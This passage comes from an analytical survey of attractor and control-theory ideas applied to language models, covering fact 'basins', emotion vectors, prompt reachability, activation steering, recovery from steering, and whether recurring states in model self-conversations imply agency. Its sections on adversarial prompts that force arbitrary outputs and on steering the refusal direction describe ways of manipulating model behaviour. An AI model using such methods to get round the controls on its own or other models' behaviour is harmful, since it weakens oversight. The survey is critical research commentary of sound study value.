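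The two-cause source shows why a correction is needed. A single A raises the belief from 0.5 by 0.3, and each step multiplies this effect by 0.8. After one A, this gives 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, which is exact. After two, adding their separate effects to 0.5 gives 0.93, but the true belief is 0.84. After three, the sum is 1.09, which is too large to be a probability, and the true belief is 0.86.

This transformer therefore computes each belief separately, using the tokens rather than the previous belief. If we changed the final vector at one position without changing the tokens, the belief at the next position would stay the same. Similarly, an almanac that lists the position of Mars for every date represents an orbit, but changing one entry doesn't change the next. In a recurrent network that stored and updated b, a change to the belief would carry over to the next step, then fade as the maps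 brought the changed and original beliefs together.

The fractal is an attractor of the Bayesian update rule, and the trained model represents it. This representation is still relevant to memory because it shows what the model extracts from its record of earlier tokens.

Later work examines how the idea could scale up. A source with five independent parts, each with three hidden states, has 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers to describe. Tracking each part separately takes only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that models converge to the ten-dimensional form during training, and that they also separate parts that depend on each other in a chain. A large model would then need far fewer dimensions to represent belief states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such structures in models trained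 on natural text, but the true hidden causes of natural text are unknown, so candidate structures can't be checked against them.

### Stored facts as basins

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, use the language of attractors to describe facts stored in a model's weights. They invented 1,600 entities, gave each a five-digit code, and taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B by training adapters, which are small additions to selected weight matrices. They trained some models on a single phrasing of the question and others on 53 phrasings.

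An entity's basin centre is the average, over several phrasings, of the final-layer hidden state just before the first digit of its code. A query's margin is its distance to the nearest centre. In the model trained on many phrasings, the margin averaged 22 for stored entities and 133 for unseen ones. The model gave confident codes for the unseen entities too. A threshold on the margin could reject all of these invented codes without rejecting any correct ones. A threshold on the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is confident, would have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers.

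Liang and colleagues also tested conflicts by putting a code in the context that differed from the stored one, then asking for the entity's code. After training on one phrasing, the model never gave the stored code. It gave the code from the context in 99.5% of cases when the adapter changed only queries and keys, and in 40.5% when it changed the MLPs and all of these attention weights. Otherwise it gave neither code. After training on many phrasings, a model with an adapter in its MLPs recalled every stored code but could no longer copy a code from the context, even for entities it had not learned. When the two sources disagreed, it got the first digit of the stored code right about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit, while the entropy stayed flat throughout.

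In their account, training on many phrasings deepens the basins until they override the context. A simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore the context, since none of these training examples required it to read a code from there and some put irrelevant text before the question.

**Confident hallucination.** Liang and colleagues also derive a law for C, the fraction of wrong answers that have very low entropy:

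C = exp(−c/Δ̄)

In the tested models, the entropy falls below the limit of 0.1 when the gap between the top two logits exceeds about 5. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share above a cutoff c is exp(−c/Δ̄), where c is about 5.9. Using each model's own cutoff, the formula predicts 21% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and the measured share was 20%. For the 0.5-billion-parameter version, it predicts 0.2%, and the measured share was 0.3%.

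Larger models in this study made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were confident. For the largest Qwen model tested, confident errors made up about 7% of all answers on TriviaQA and 18% on a second benchmark. Factors other than size also matter, since SmolLM2-1.7B made almost no confident errors while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B made them in 2% of its TriviaQA answers. The law follows from softmax and the distribution of the logit gaps, so it would hold whether or not the facts had basins.

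### Do these basins meet the definition?

The final hidden state never passes through the model's layers again, so an average at the final layer is not a fixed point. This contradicts Liang and colleagues, who treat memorized facts as fixed points of the layers and write that their dynamical framing "is exact, not a metaphor". The concept clusters of Chytas and Singh are not fixed points either.

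Their experiments don't show attraction either. They added random noise to the input embeddings and checked whether the model still produced the right code. With noise about 23% as long as an embedding, the model trained on many phrasings made no errors, and the one trained on a single phrasing made about 4%. With noise twice as long, the error rates were about 6% and 91%. Varied training therefore makes recall more robust, but, as with activation plateaus, a stable output doesn't show that the hidden state returns. They also take the large symmetric part of the MLP's Jacobian as evidence for deep basins, but they measure its squared size, which doesn't show whether the map shrinks or stretches distances.

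Their own data give a stronger reason to doubt that recall means falling into a distinct basin. If it did, perfect recall should come with a clear margin. After training on one phrasing, the model with an adapter in its MLPs recalled the codes of the 1,600 entities perfectly in that phrasing, yet the margin separated stored from unseen entities with a score of only 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5. In another of their models, the separation was perfect at layers 29 and 30 but dropped to 0.73 by the last layer, so here too the clustering seems to be temporary.

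On 196 questions about capitals, languages and continents, the margin perfectly separated right from wrong answers in the original model, without an adapter. However, the researchers built centres only for facts the model had answered correctly, so only correct answers had their own centre nearby. Centres built from capitals alone scored 0.17 on questions about languages and 0.53 on continents. The margin is a promising way to recognize queries close to facts already checked, but it has not been shown to measure whether a model knows something.

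*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) instead posits basins in the generation process, one for correct answers and another for hallucinated ones. Each generation step maps the hidden state at a given layer to the next state at that layer. In the experiments, disturbing a single step turned correct answers into hallucinations in up to 87.5% of cases. Corrections were rarer, peaking at 29.2% in a test at layer 20, against a baseline of 10.4%. The paper interprets this asymmetry as a sign of a wide, stable basin around the hallucination.

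The newest hidden state doesn't determine the next one without the rest of the context, so a map from one to the next is not well defined on its own. Another possible explanation is that a wrong token stays in the text after the disturbance is undone, and the model attends to it at every later step. There are also many more ways to make an answer wrong than to make it right.

### Moods and personas

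A model's apparent mood is a good test case, because human moods usually outlast the events that cause them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They then averaged its hidden states for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion. Adding these vectors to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour, so they capture something the model uses.

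The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. Their activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone well (r = 0.87) but was only weakly related to their activity at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11). When a text described one person as calm and another as upset, each return to one of them reactivated the vector for that person's emotion, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

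In one pair of prompts, a user said that their marriage had been going either badly or well, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. Over the shared words, the two prompts produced similar activity in the early layers but different activity in the late layers, and the difference was especially large just before the reply. Since the shared tokens were the same, the difference can only have come through attention to the earlier part of the message. A mood can therefore affect later text without self-sustaining activity.

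Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to recognize which of 15 emotions a speaker had, including in dialogues where the speaker hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy was 39% when the conversation was on a neutral topic and 71% to 83% in the other conditions, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. They conclude that a lasting state, if there is one, is either nonlinear or implicit in the keys and values, from which attention can recall it when needed. They caution that their methods could have missed one.

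*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) reports a related gap, in which emotion features are active when a model first processes an experience but absent when it later recalls it. The paper proposes recognizing a similar context at an early layer and adding the original emotion vector at a late one. The added system would then carry the vector forward, and the vector would fail the cache test because recomputing from the tokens alone would not restore it.

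The emotion vectors aren't specific to a particular persona either. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, but found none reserved for the assistant. Both sets stayed much the same when they replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters.

A persona can still be stable, because training can build a disposition into the weights. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, increased the model's activity along vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and reduced it along "playful" and "enthusiastic". The shifts were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90). They were already present just before the model's first reply, when it had no text of its own to reread.

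## Control: steering a trajectory

Training shapes a model's lasting tendencies, but people can also change its behaviour while it runs by rewording a prompt, adding a steering vector or adjusting the temperature. Control theory, the branch of engineering used to design thermostats and autopilots, studies how far such inputs can move a system and how to choose them.

### Inputs, reachable states and feedback

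A controlled system has an input u as well as a state x. A state is reachable from a given start if some sequence of inputs takes the system there. The system is controllable if every state is reachable from every start. Under the rule x → 0.5x + u, the system can reach any number in one step if u can be any number. If u must stay between −1 and 1, a system that starts at 0 can get close to 2 but never reach it.

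Open-loop control fixes all the inputs in advance, while feedback control measures the state and chooses the next input accordingly. For example, the rule x → 1.5x − 1 + u has a fixed point at 2 that repels nearby states when u is 0. Inputs planned in advance can't hold the state at 2 for long, because any error in the starting value grows by 50% per step. Feedback can create an attractor that the uncontrolled system lacks. Setting u = −(x − 2) turns the rule into x → 0.5x + 1, which makes 2 an attractor.

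*When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys three ways to control a language model: optimizing its input, editing its weights, and intervening on its hidden states. Prompt tokens change the token sequence, which is the complete state during generation. A steering vector changes hidden states and, through them, the KV cache. Temperature is a weaker input because it changes how often the sampler picks less likely tokens but not the ranking of tokens, so it can't favour one topic over another.

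### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines an output y as reachable from a text x₀ if some prompt placed before x₀ makes the model continue with y. The definition assumes greedy decoding and excludes the trivial solution in which the user writes y. A model is output controllable if every token sequence is reachable from every text.

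Short prompts can't reach every possible output. Falcon-7B, one of the models Bhargava and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each prompt has exactly one greedy continuation, so prompts of up to 10 tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of all possible 11-token outputs. The researchers therefore use a statistical measure. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of texts and target outputs if prompts of at most k tokens reach the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

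"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports a search for prompts of up to 10 tokens that would make a model produce a single target token after a passage from Wikipedia. In three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, such prompts made the actual next token the model's top choice in at least 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens the model ranked highest, the figure was at least 85%. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it was 46% in Falcon-7B, and a target's rank hardly affected the length of the prompt it needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't show that no prompt exists.

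Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for a single attention layer with k control tokens and m tokens of given text. The output at each position of the given text is an average of value vectors from both groups. To reach a target vector, the control tokens must cancel every part of the output that is perpendicular to it. They can't do so if

|y⊥| > k·e^α·σ·M / g

Here y⊥ is the perpendicular part of the output that the given text produces on its own, M is the maximum length of a control token's vector, and σ is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. The term e^α is the largest unnormalized attention weight a control token can receive, and g is the sum of the unnormalized weights on the given text.

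This bound excludes little when the given text is short. Suppose vectors in both groups have the same maximum length. Then y⊥ can't be longer than σM, so the condition requires g to exceed k·e^α. But g can't exceed m·e^α, so the theorem can exclude an output only if the given tokens outnumber the control tokens and the average weight of the given tokens exceeds k/m of its largest possible value. With 10 control tokens, that fraction is a third for 30 given tokens and 1% for 1,000. The theorem also leaves out the residual connection, the MLP and all other layers.

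In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) ask whether a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so under plain sampling every text is reachable in the sense that it could occur. But a 20-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.001 has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Soatto and colleagues therefore require that the target be reached with a probability close to 1. They also consider only "meaningful" sentences, which people could have assembled from pieces of text on the Internet, and define a meaning as a class of sentences that the model treats as equivalent.

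The theorems assume that the user and the model take turns adding one token, and that the user wants to determine the last few tokens of the context. A necessary condition for this is that every possible next token can be produced by some choice of earlier context, whatever the most recent tokens are. A sufficient condition is that, with the rest of the context fixed, every possible next token results from exactly one choice of a particular token. Real models almost certainly fail the sufficient condition. If the fixed part ends in "the United States of", most choices of an earlier token will leave "America" as the top prediction, and the condition fails if even two choices give the same result.

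To argue that prompts can control a model's meanings, Soatto and colleagues postulate that the model's map is effectively one-to-one and that a suitable prompt can reach each meaning. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, so their work gives conditions for controllability more than evidence of it. They point out that a designer could use the same controllability to keep a model away from unwanted meanings.

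*GenCtrl* (2026) extends the definitions to multi-turn dialogues and estimates reachable and controllable sets for current language and image models. It reports that the models are rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. This is compatible with the 97% that Bhargava and colleagues found, because they sought a prompt that would produce a single token after a single text, and allowed prompts that make no sense to a reader, whereas controllability requires every target to be reachable from every starting point.

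### Steering as a displacement

With a steering vector u(ℓ), the update at layer ℓ becomes x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)) + u(ℓ). If δ(ℓ) is the resulting displacement from the unsteered trajectory and J_ℓ is the layer's Jacobian, then for small displacements

δ(ℓ+1) ≈ J_ℓ δ(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

Doubling the vector then doubles its effect, but only within a range of strengths. A weak vector may do little if the state lies on an activation plateau, and a strong one can make the text incoherent or, in Jones's feedback loop, turn a cycle into chaos. During generation, the vector also affects the chosen tokens and the KV cache, so its effect can continue after the vector is removed.

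*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2025) interprets common steering methods as proportional controllers, whose correction is a multiple of the current error. Under a constant disturbance, such a controller stops short of its target. For example, x → x + 1 − 0.5x has a disturbance of 1 and a correction of −0.5x, and it settles at 2 instead of the target of 0. The paper adds an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error and removes this offset, and a derivative term, which damps overshooting. It reports more reliable steering across several model families.

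Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that this method computes its signals in advance, which makes it effectively open-loop. Their own controller measures the hidden state x of the last token at every layer. To reduce toxicity, they subtract the average state for toxic prompts from the average for harmless ones and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v. The intervention is

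u = (β* − v·x) K v

where β* is the target value of v·x and K is a matrix chosen with a classical method, the linear quadratic regulator. The method minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared interventions over all layers, and uses the Jacobians to anticipate what later layers will do to each push. In one dimension with one step, minimizing (e + u)² + r·u² for an error e gives u = −e/(1 + r). With r = 1, the controller removes half the error, and a larger r makes it gentler.

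Skifstad and colleagues compute K once per layer and reuse it for every text, which works only if a layer's Jacobian changes little between texts. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between the Jacobians' strongest output directions reached about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) in the early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same topic.

They also prove a bound on the tracking error. The bound is the sum of the initial deviation and the errors from each layer's nonlinearity, each multiplied by how much the later layers stretch or shrink it under control. If the controlled layers contract, earlier errors shrink. However, the proof assumes that the controller responds to the whole deviation from a reference path, while the controller they use on text responds only to the error along v. The bound also covers only hidden states, not the toxicity of the text.

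The measured effects are large, but some have a cost:

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | Truthfulness score | MMLU with truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

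The perplexity figures come from the toxicity experiment. The truthfulness score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. Steering towards truthfulness lowered the two Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about seven points.

Feedback explains only part of the improvement. Skifstad and colleagues compared Nguyen and colleagues' controller, which uses precomputed signals, with a version that measures the state during the run. The share of toxic outputs hardly differed in Gemma-2-2B (0.86% and 0.80%) or Llama-3-8B (0.70% and 0.66%), but it fell from 3.52% to 0.60% in Qwen2.5-14B. The two versions also had different targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

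### Recovery while the steering continues

Models sometimes return to their task while the steering vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered every generated token towards an unrelated concept. They chose the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In 7.4% of 4,877 responses, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. About half of these restarts, or 3.8% of all responses, improved the answer. In one case, the first attempt at a question about probability discussed standing and sitting and scored 0, while the second was mostly relevant and scored 75. The four smaller models recovered this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892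 trials.

The off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. When McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama the opening of an off-topic response without steering, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts succeeded. In comparable steered runs, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts succeeded.

They then asked what keeps the text on topic after a restart. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic prefix, while the original text that followed the restarts scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest, because they count a restart as a recovery only if it improved the answer. The 54.5 therefore comes from text already known to be good. Sampling new continuations from just after each restart phrase would remove this advantage.

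Zeroing 26 hidden features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while zeroing random features did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features may simply help the model recognize that its text is off topic.

Kelly argues in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* that a system near a stable attractor would recover in this way, but a simple attractor would not recover under a constant push. Adding 1 at every step to the rule x → 0.5x + 1 moves its fixed point from 2 to 4, and the state settles there. To bring the state back to 2 while the push continues, some process has to detect the error and oppose it, as an integral term does in a controller. In a language model, attention to the off-topic text can do this.

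Correction from the text and an attractor are not mutually exclusive, however. The text is part of the complete state, so if reading off-topic text reliably led the model back to its task, on-topic writing would be attractor-like in the full system. An experiment could separate the effects by letting a model write 200 steered tokens, switching the steering off, and continuing from four contexts:

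| | Cache computed with steering | Cache recomputed without steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-topic text** | Both traces of the steering remain | Only the text remains |
| **On-topic text** | Only the hidden trace remains | Neither remains |

If the model returns to the topic only in response to the text in its context, it should return equally often from both off-topic contexts. Feeding the same further tokens to both on-topic contexts and measuring the distance between their hidden states would test whether the effect of steering on those states fades by itself. The distance would shrink somewhat anyway, because the steered positions receive a smaller share of attention as the text grows. Holding the attention weights on those positions fixed would show how much of the shrinkage this explains.

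Showing that the topic is an attractor would also require testing off-topic passages of many lengths and subjects. After nearly all small displacements, the text should return to the topic and stay there. The explicit restart rate of at most 13.5% gives little support for this, unless most returns happen without a restart phrase.

### Breaking repetition loops

Farid tested three controllers on GPT-2's repetition loops. Raising the temperature when a loop began reduced the share of texts ending in a loop from 68% to 6% at a base temperature of 0.3, but 94% of the texts remained repetitive. Going back to the first token of the loop and sampling again removed all exact loops at a temperature of 0.5, but 91% of the texts remained repetitive. The third, a feedback controller, adjusted the temperature according to how repetitive and surprising the recent text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts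 were coherent, compared with 82% at the best fixed temperature.

Farid's explanation is that all three controllers act on the noise, while the trap is stored in the context. The logit gap grows with each copy, which supports this explanation. The controller results are weaker evidence, because going back to the start of a loop also deletes the repeated text from the context, yet the new text was still repetitive. Low temperature alone could explain the repetition, since fewer than a quarter of GPT-2's texts were coherent even at a temperature of 0.6.

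The result for raising the temperature may partly reflect how Farid measured repetition. His loop detector requires three consecutive copies of a sequence, but a text counts as repetitive once about 9% of its four-token sequences are repeats. For a typical 22-token loop, the two surplus copies make up about a fifth of a 200-token text, so if the controller waits for three copies, the text already counts as repetitive when it acts. A fairer test would delete the surplus copies, continue at a temperature of 0.8, and score only the new text. Farid suggests that future controllers edit the cache or add a steering vector. A related intervention, scaling down coordinates at a shallow layer, has already more than halved looping in other models.

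### Alignment as trajectory control

Earlier researchers found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Kelly treats such directions as control signals that redirect a trajectory, and argues that their reliability also depends on the landscape, since even a strong signal might fail if the unwanted behaviour has a deep basin.

To test for basins, Kelly proposes the asymmetry coefficient A = R_out/R_in. R_in is the length of the shortest steering vector that moves a model into a mode, such as formal writing, and R_out is the length of the shortest one that moves it out. A probe on the hidden states decides when the model has crossed the threshold. Kelly expects the following patterns:

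| Explanation of a persistent mode | A | Exit from the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction from the context | About 1 | Smooth |
| Training reinforced the mode | Above 1 for reinforced modes only | Smooth |
| Generated text sustains the mode | Above 1 | Gradual |
| The mode has a basin | Above 1, even for neutral modes | Sudden, after resisting small pushes |

Kelly reports no measurements, and the test could misclassify a textbook case. The unit x → tanh(2x + u) has attractors near −0.96 and 0.96 when u is 0. If it starts at the lower attractor, it stays nearby until a constant input exceeds about 0.53, then moves to the upper one. Moving back takes an input below −0.53. Both switches are sudden and A is exactly 1, although the system has two basins. A can also exceed 1 without a basin. Suppose the probe's score starts at 0.1 in ordinary text and 0.8 in the mode, and changes in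 proportion to the push. With a threshold of 0.4, the score must fall by 0.4 to leave the mode and rise by 0.3 to enter it, so A is 0.4/0.3, or 1.33.

Kelly considers path dependence the strongest evidence for a basin. Two runs that reach the same behaviour in matched contexts by different routes should differ in how hard the mode is to leave. But if their tokens and caches are identical, so are their complete states, and they must respond identically to the same input. Any difference would have to come from something the matching missed. A more informative test would be to raise the steering strength slowly, then lower it, and check whether the model switches back at a different strength, as the unit does. A transformer would have to store this history in the text or the cache, and the four contexts described above could show which.

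### Which control claims need an attractor

Prompting a model to produce a given token requires only that some prompt lead to that token, not an attractor or even a linear response. For a steering vector to work while it is active, its effect need only be locally linear, meaning that later layers pass on the displacement roughly in proportion. Feedback steering also needs only a locally linear effect, as long as the linear approximation is good enough for the controller to correct the remaining error. Feedback can make the target stable, but this stability can disappear when the controller is switched off.

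A behaviour that continues after steering stops must be stored somewhere, and the generated text may be enough to store it. The stronger claim that a behaviour or persona returns by itself after many different disturbances requires an attractor. To show that a model has several basins, researchers must find more than one such behaviour under the same settings, and disturbances large enough to move the model from one to another.

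## Emergent agency: arguments from attractors

Some people take a behaviour or persona that keeps coming back as a sign of agency, meaning that the model has aims or a self of its own. Their argument has three premises:

1. After a disturbance, the model returns to certain states.
2. Those states express a goal or a self.
3. The return is the model's own doing.

The conclusion is that the model has agency. Each premise needs its own evidence, because a system can meet one without meeting the others. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that a state expresses the model's goal, because anyone who accepts it has nearly accepted that the model has goals.

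### Optimization as return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) offers the best theoretical support for the argument. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad basin of attraction to a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. A building site with its builders qualifies, because if someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders put them back. Flint notes that this definition is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors.

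The definition of an optimizing system rightly requires recovery after a disturbance. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in, so the capped bottle isn't an optimizing system. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in its new orbit after being pushed out of the old one. A chatbot may stay polite through an ordinary conversation only because nothing disturbed its politeness, so this doesn't show that it would recover.

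One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes √2 by repeating the step x → x − 0.004·x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites x while the program runs, it still arrives at √2 as long as the new value is in the basin of attraction. This basin is smaller than Flint's estimate, which includes every number the computer can represent, so the extent of a basin has to be tested even for a one-line rule. From −1, x goes to −√2. From 0, x stays at 0. From 30, x jumps to −78, then to about 1,800, and never comes back.

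An optimizing system does not have to be an agent. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it sprouts a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but he does not count it as a goal-directed agent. *Defining optimization*, a page on the same research problem, treats attractors as a "boring" kind of optimization and agents as a more interesting class. It also notes that no formal definition is generally accepted.

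Everyday examples support this distinction. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. A thermostat turns on the heating when someone opens a window. A model in a repetition loop mostly goes back to repeating itself after a program interrupts the loop. None of these is an agent in the ordinary sense. The thermostat is even retargetable, a property Flint associates with agents, because a slight turn of the dial gives it a new target.

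Flint contrasts a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but the robot can lift it over. William James drew a similar distinction in 1890. Iron filings stay pressed against a card that separates them from a magnet, whereas Romeo finds another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him.

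Finding a way around an obstacle is not quite enough to show agency, because a stream also flows around a rock. But the stream moves downhill at every point, while a robot that must raise a ball before lowering it to a target first moves the ball away from that target. This is much harder to explain without some representation of the target and the obstacle.

### Conversations between copies of a model

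The best-known candidates for states that language models move to by themselves come from conversations between two copies of one model. Anthropic described them in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing before release. Anthropic's researchers connected two copies and gave them a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

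An attractor should draw in conversations from many different starting points, but these prompts all encouraged much the same kind of conversation. Anthropic's automated safety tests covered a wider range by giving the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. The blissful state also occurred in these tests, but only about 13% of the conversations reached it within 50 turns.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a larger comparison in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model:

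| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blissful affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The blissful state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards.

A forum post from February 2026, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, extended the experiment to models from other companies. Each model started from five different prompts and ended in roughly the same state each time. One pair of copies ended by repeating two short sentences about grades word for word. However, the five prompts were all variations on "You have complete freedom to discuss whatever you want", so the agreement provides little evidence about the size of the basin. A commenter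 also doubted one reported end state, a "secretly human" reveal. That conversation was still changing when it reached the 30-turn limit, so the reveal looked more like a passing slip.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) tested a wider range of starting points. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics with a copy of themselves or with another model. Conversations between copies moved towards end regions specific to the model rather than the topic. When two different models debated, the conversation usually ended between their two regions, and some models influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku shifted its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

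A conversation between two models can settle closer to one model's style even if neither model is pursuing a goal. Suppose x measures some feature of style, and the first model moves x halfway to 0 on each of its turns, while the second moves it a tenth of the way to 1. Then x eventually alternates between about 0.09 and 0.18, much closer to 0 than to 1.

These experiments show that conversations converge, but they do not test whether a conversation returns to its end state after a disturbance. One could test this by inserting an unrelated request after a pair reaches its end state and counting how often the pair returns to it.

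The end state also depends on whether the models can end the conversation. When Anthropic let the two copies of Claude Opus 4 do so, they stopped after about seven turns, usually without reaching the blissful state. If they had been seeking that state, we would expect them to keep talking until they reached it. In the standard setup, the program requires another reply even after both copies have said goodbye. This probably also explains why Claude Mythos Preview so often ended up discussing why the conversation would not end.

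### Small habits, amplified

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander (2025) compares these conversations to an image generator repeatedly redrawing its own output. A slight bias in each step builds up until the image is a caricature. In Claude's case, the bias could be what an interviewer in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025) calls a mild inclination to be nice and helpful. In the same interview, the Anthropic researcher who ran the conversations recalls that basically all of them followed the same path.

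A simple rule shows how strong the amplification can be. Suppose each reply keeps 95% of the conversation's current warmth and adds 1 unit, so that x → 0.95x + 1. Starting from 0, the warmth reaches about 16 after 30 replies and approaches 20. If a human partner pulls the tone back towards neutral, so that only half the warmth carries over each round, it levels off at 2, and the model's tendency to add warmth would be barely noticeable in ordinary use.

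According to this explanation, there is an attractor, since 20 attracts every starting value under the rule above, but the state does not express a goal.

Agreeableness can explain why copies reinforce each other, but not why they talk about consciousness. The topic may come from the training data, which contains many stories and essays about machine minds, or from training the model to discuss its own nature openly. Anthropic writes that the behaviour emerged "without intentional training", which is compatible with an unintended effect of training. The changes between generations also point to training. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The behaviour could still reflect a goal, since any goal a model had would presumably come from training too. Telling one copy to disagree with the other would help separate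 the effects of agreeableness and training. If agreement drives the escalation, the copies should still discuss consciousness but without becoming rapturous.

Anthropic leaves open whether such patterns are personalities or only trained habits of style. Its description gives little evidence that they express goals. Some pairs of copies began by inventing a small task to work on together, but this structure faded within a few turns, and the copies then tried to finish or drifted into loops "with no outwardly apparent purpose".

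### An identity document in activation space

Models used as long-running agents often start each session by reading a document that describes who they are. *Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) tested whether such a document places a model in a stable region of its hidden-state space. Vasilenko took a 609-word description of an agent called YAR, wrote seven paraphrases of it, and prepared seven documents about other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach. Llama 3.1 8B read each document once, and Vasilenko averaged its hidden states over all tokens. At layer 24, the average cosine distance was 0.007 between versions of the YAR document and 0.022 between those versions and the other agents' documents. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

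Vasilenko rightly calls this a geometric claim rather than a dynamical one. The experiment, like Chytas and Singh's work on concept attractors, shows only that similar texts produce similar averages. Paraphrases of a document about one of the other agents, a financial analyst called Sigma, also clustered, so the effect is not specific to YAR or to its more elaborate identity. YAR's cluster was somewhat tighter than Sigma's, which Vasilenko attributes to YAR's richer description. But the YAR document was also four times as long, and an average over more tokens varies less.

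The clustering vanished when Vasilenko used only the last token's hidden state. At layer 8, the distances were 0.234 within the YAR group and 0.238 between groups. Paraphrases share much of their vocabulary, which alone would make their averaged hidden states similar. Measuring the same distances at layer zero, before the first transformer block, would show how much of the clustering comes from the words.

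A further test gave Llama the paper about YAR instead of the identity document. Its average state was 0.268 from the centre of the YAR cluster, compared with 0.762 for a neutral prompt. On this basis, Vasilenko distinguishes between knowing about an identity and operating as that identity. However, an unrelated paper on protein folding reduced the distance to 0.347, which is 84% of the reduction produced by the YAR paper, so most of the movement has nothing to do with YAR.

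The evidence that the cluster affects behaviour is also weak. A steering vector towards it raised Llama's score for YAR-like answers from 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5. Vasilenko used five prompts and judged each answer on five yes-or-no criteria, so the gain is two judgements out of 25. Stronger steering lowered the score below its starting value.

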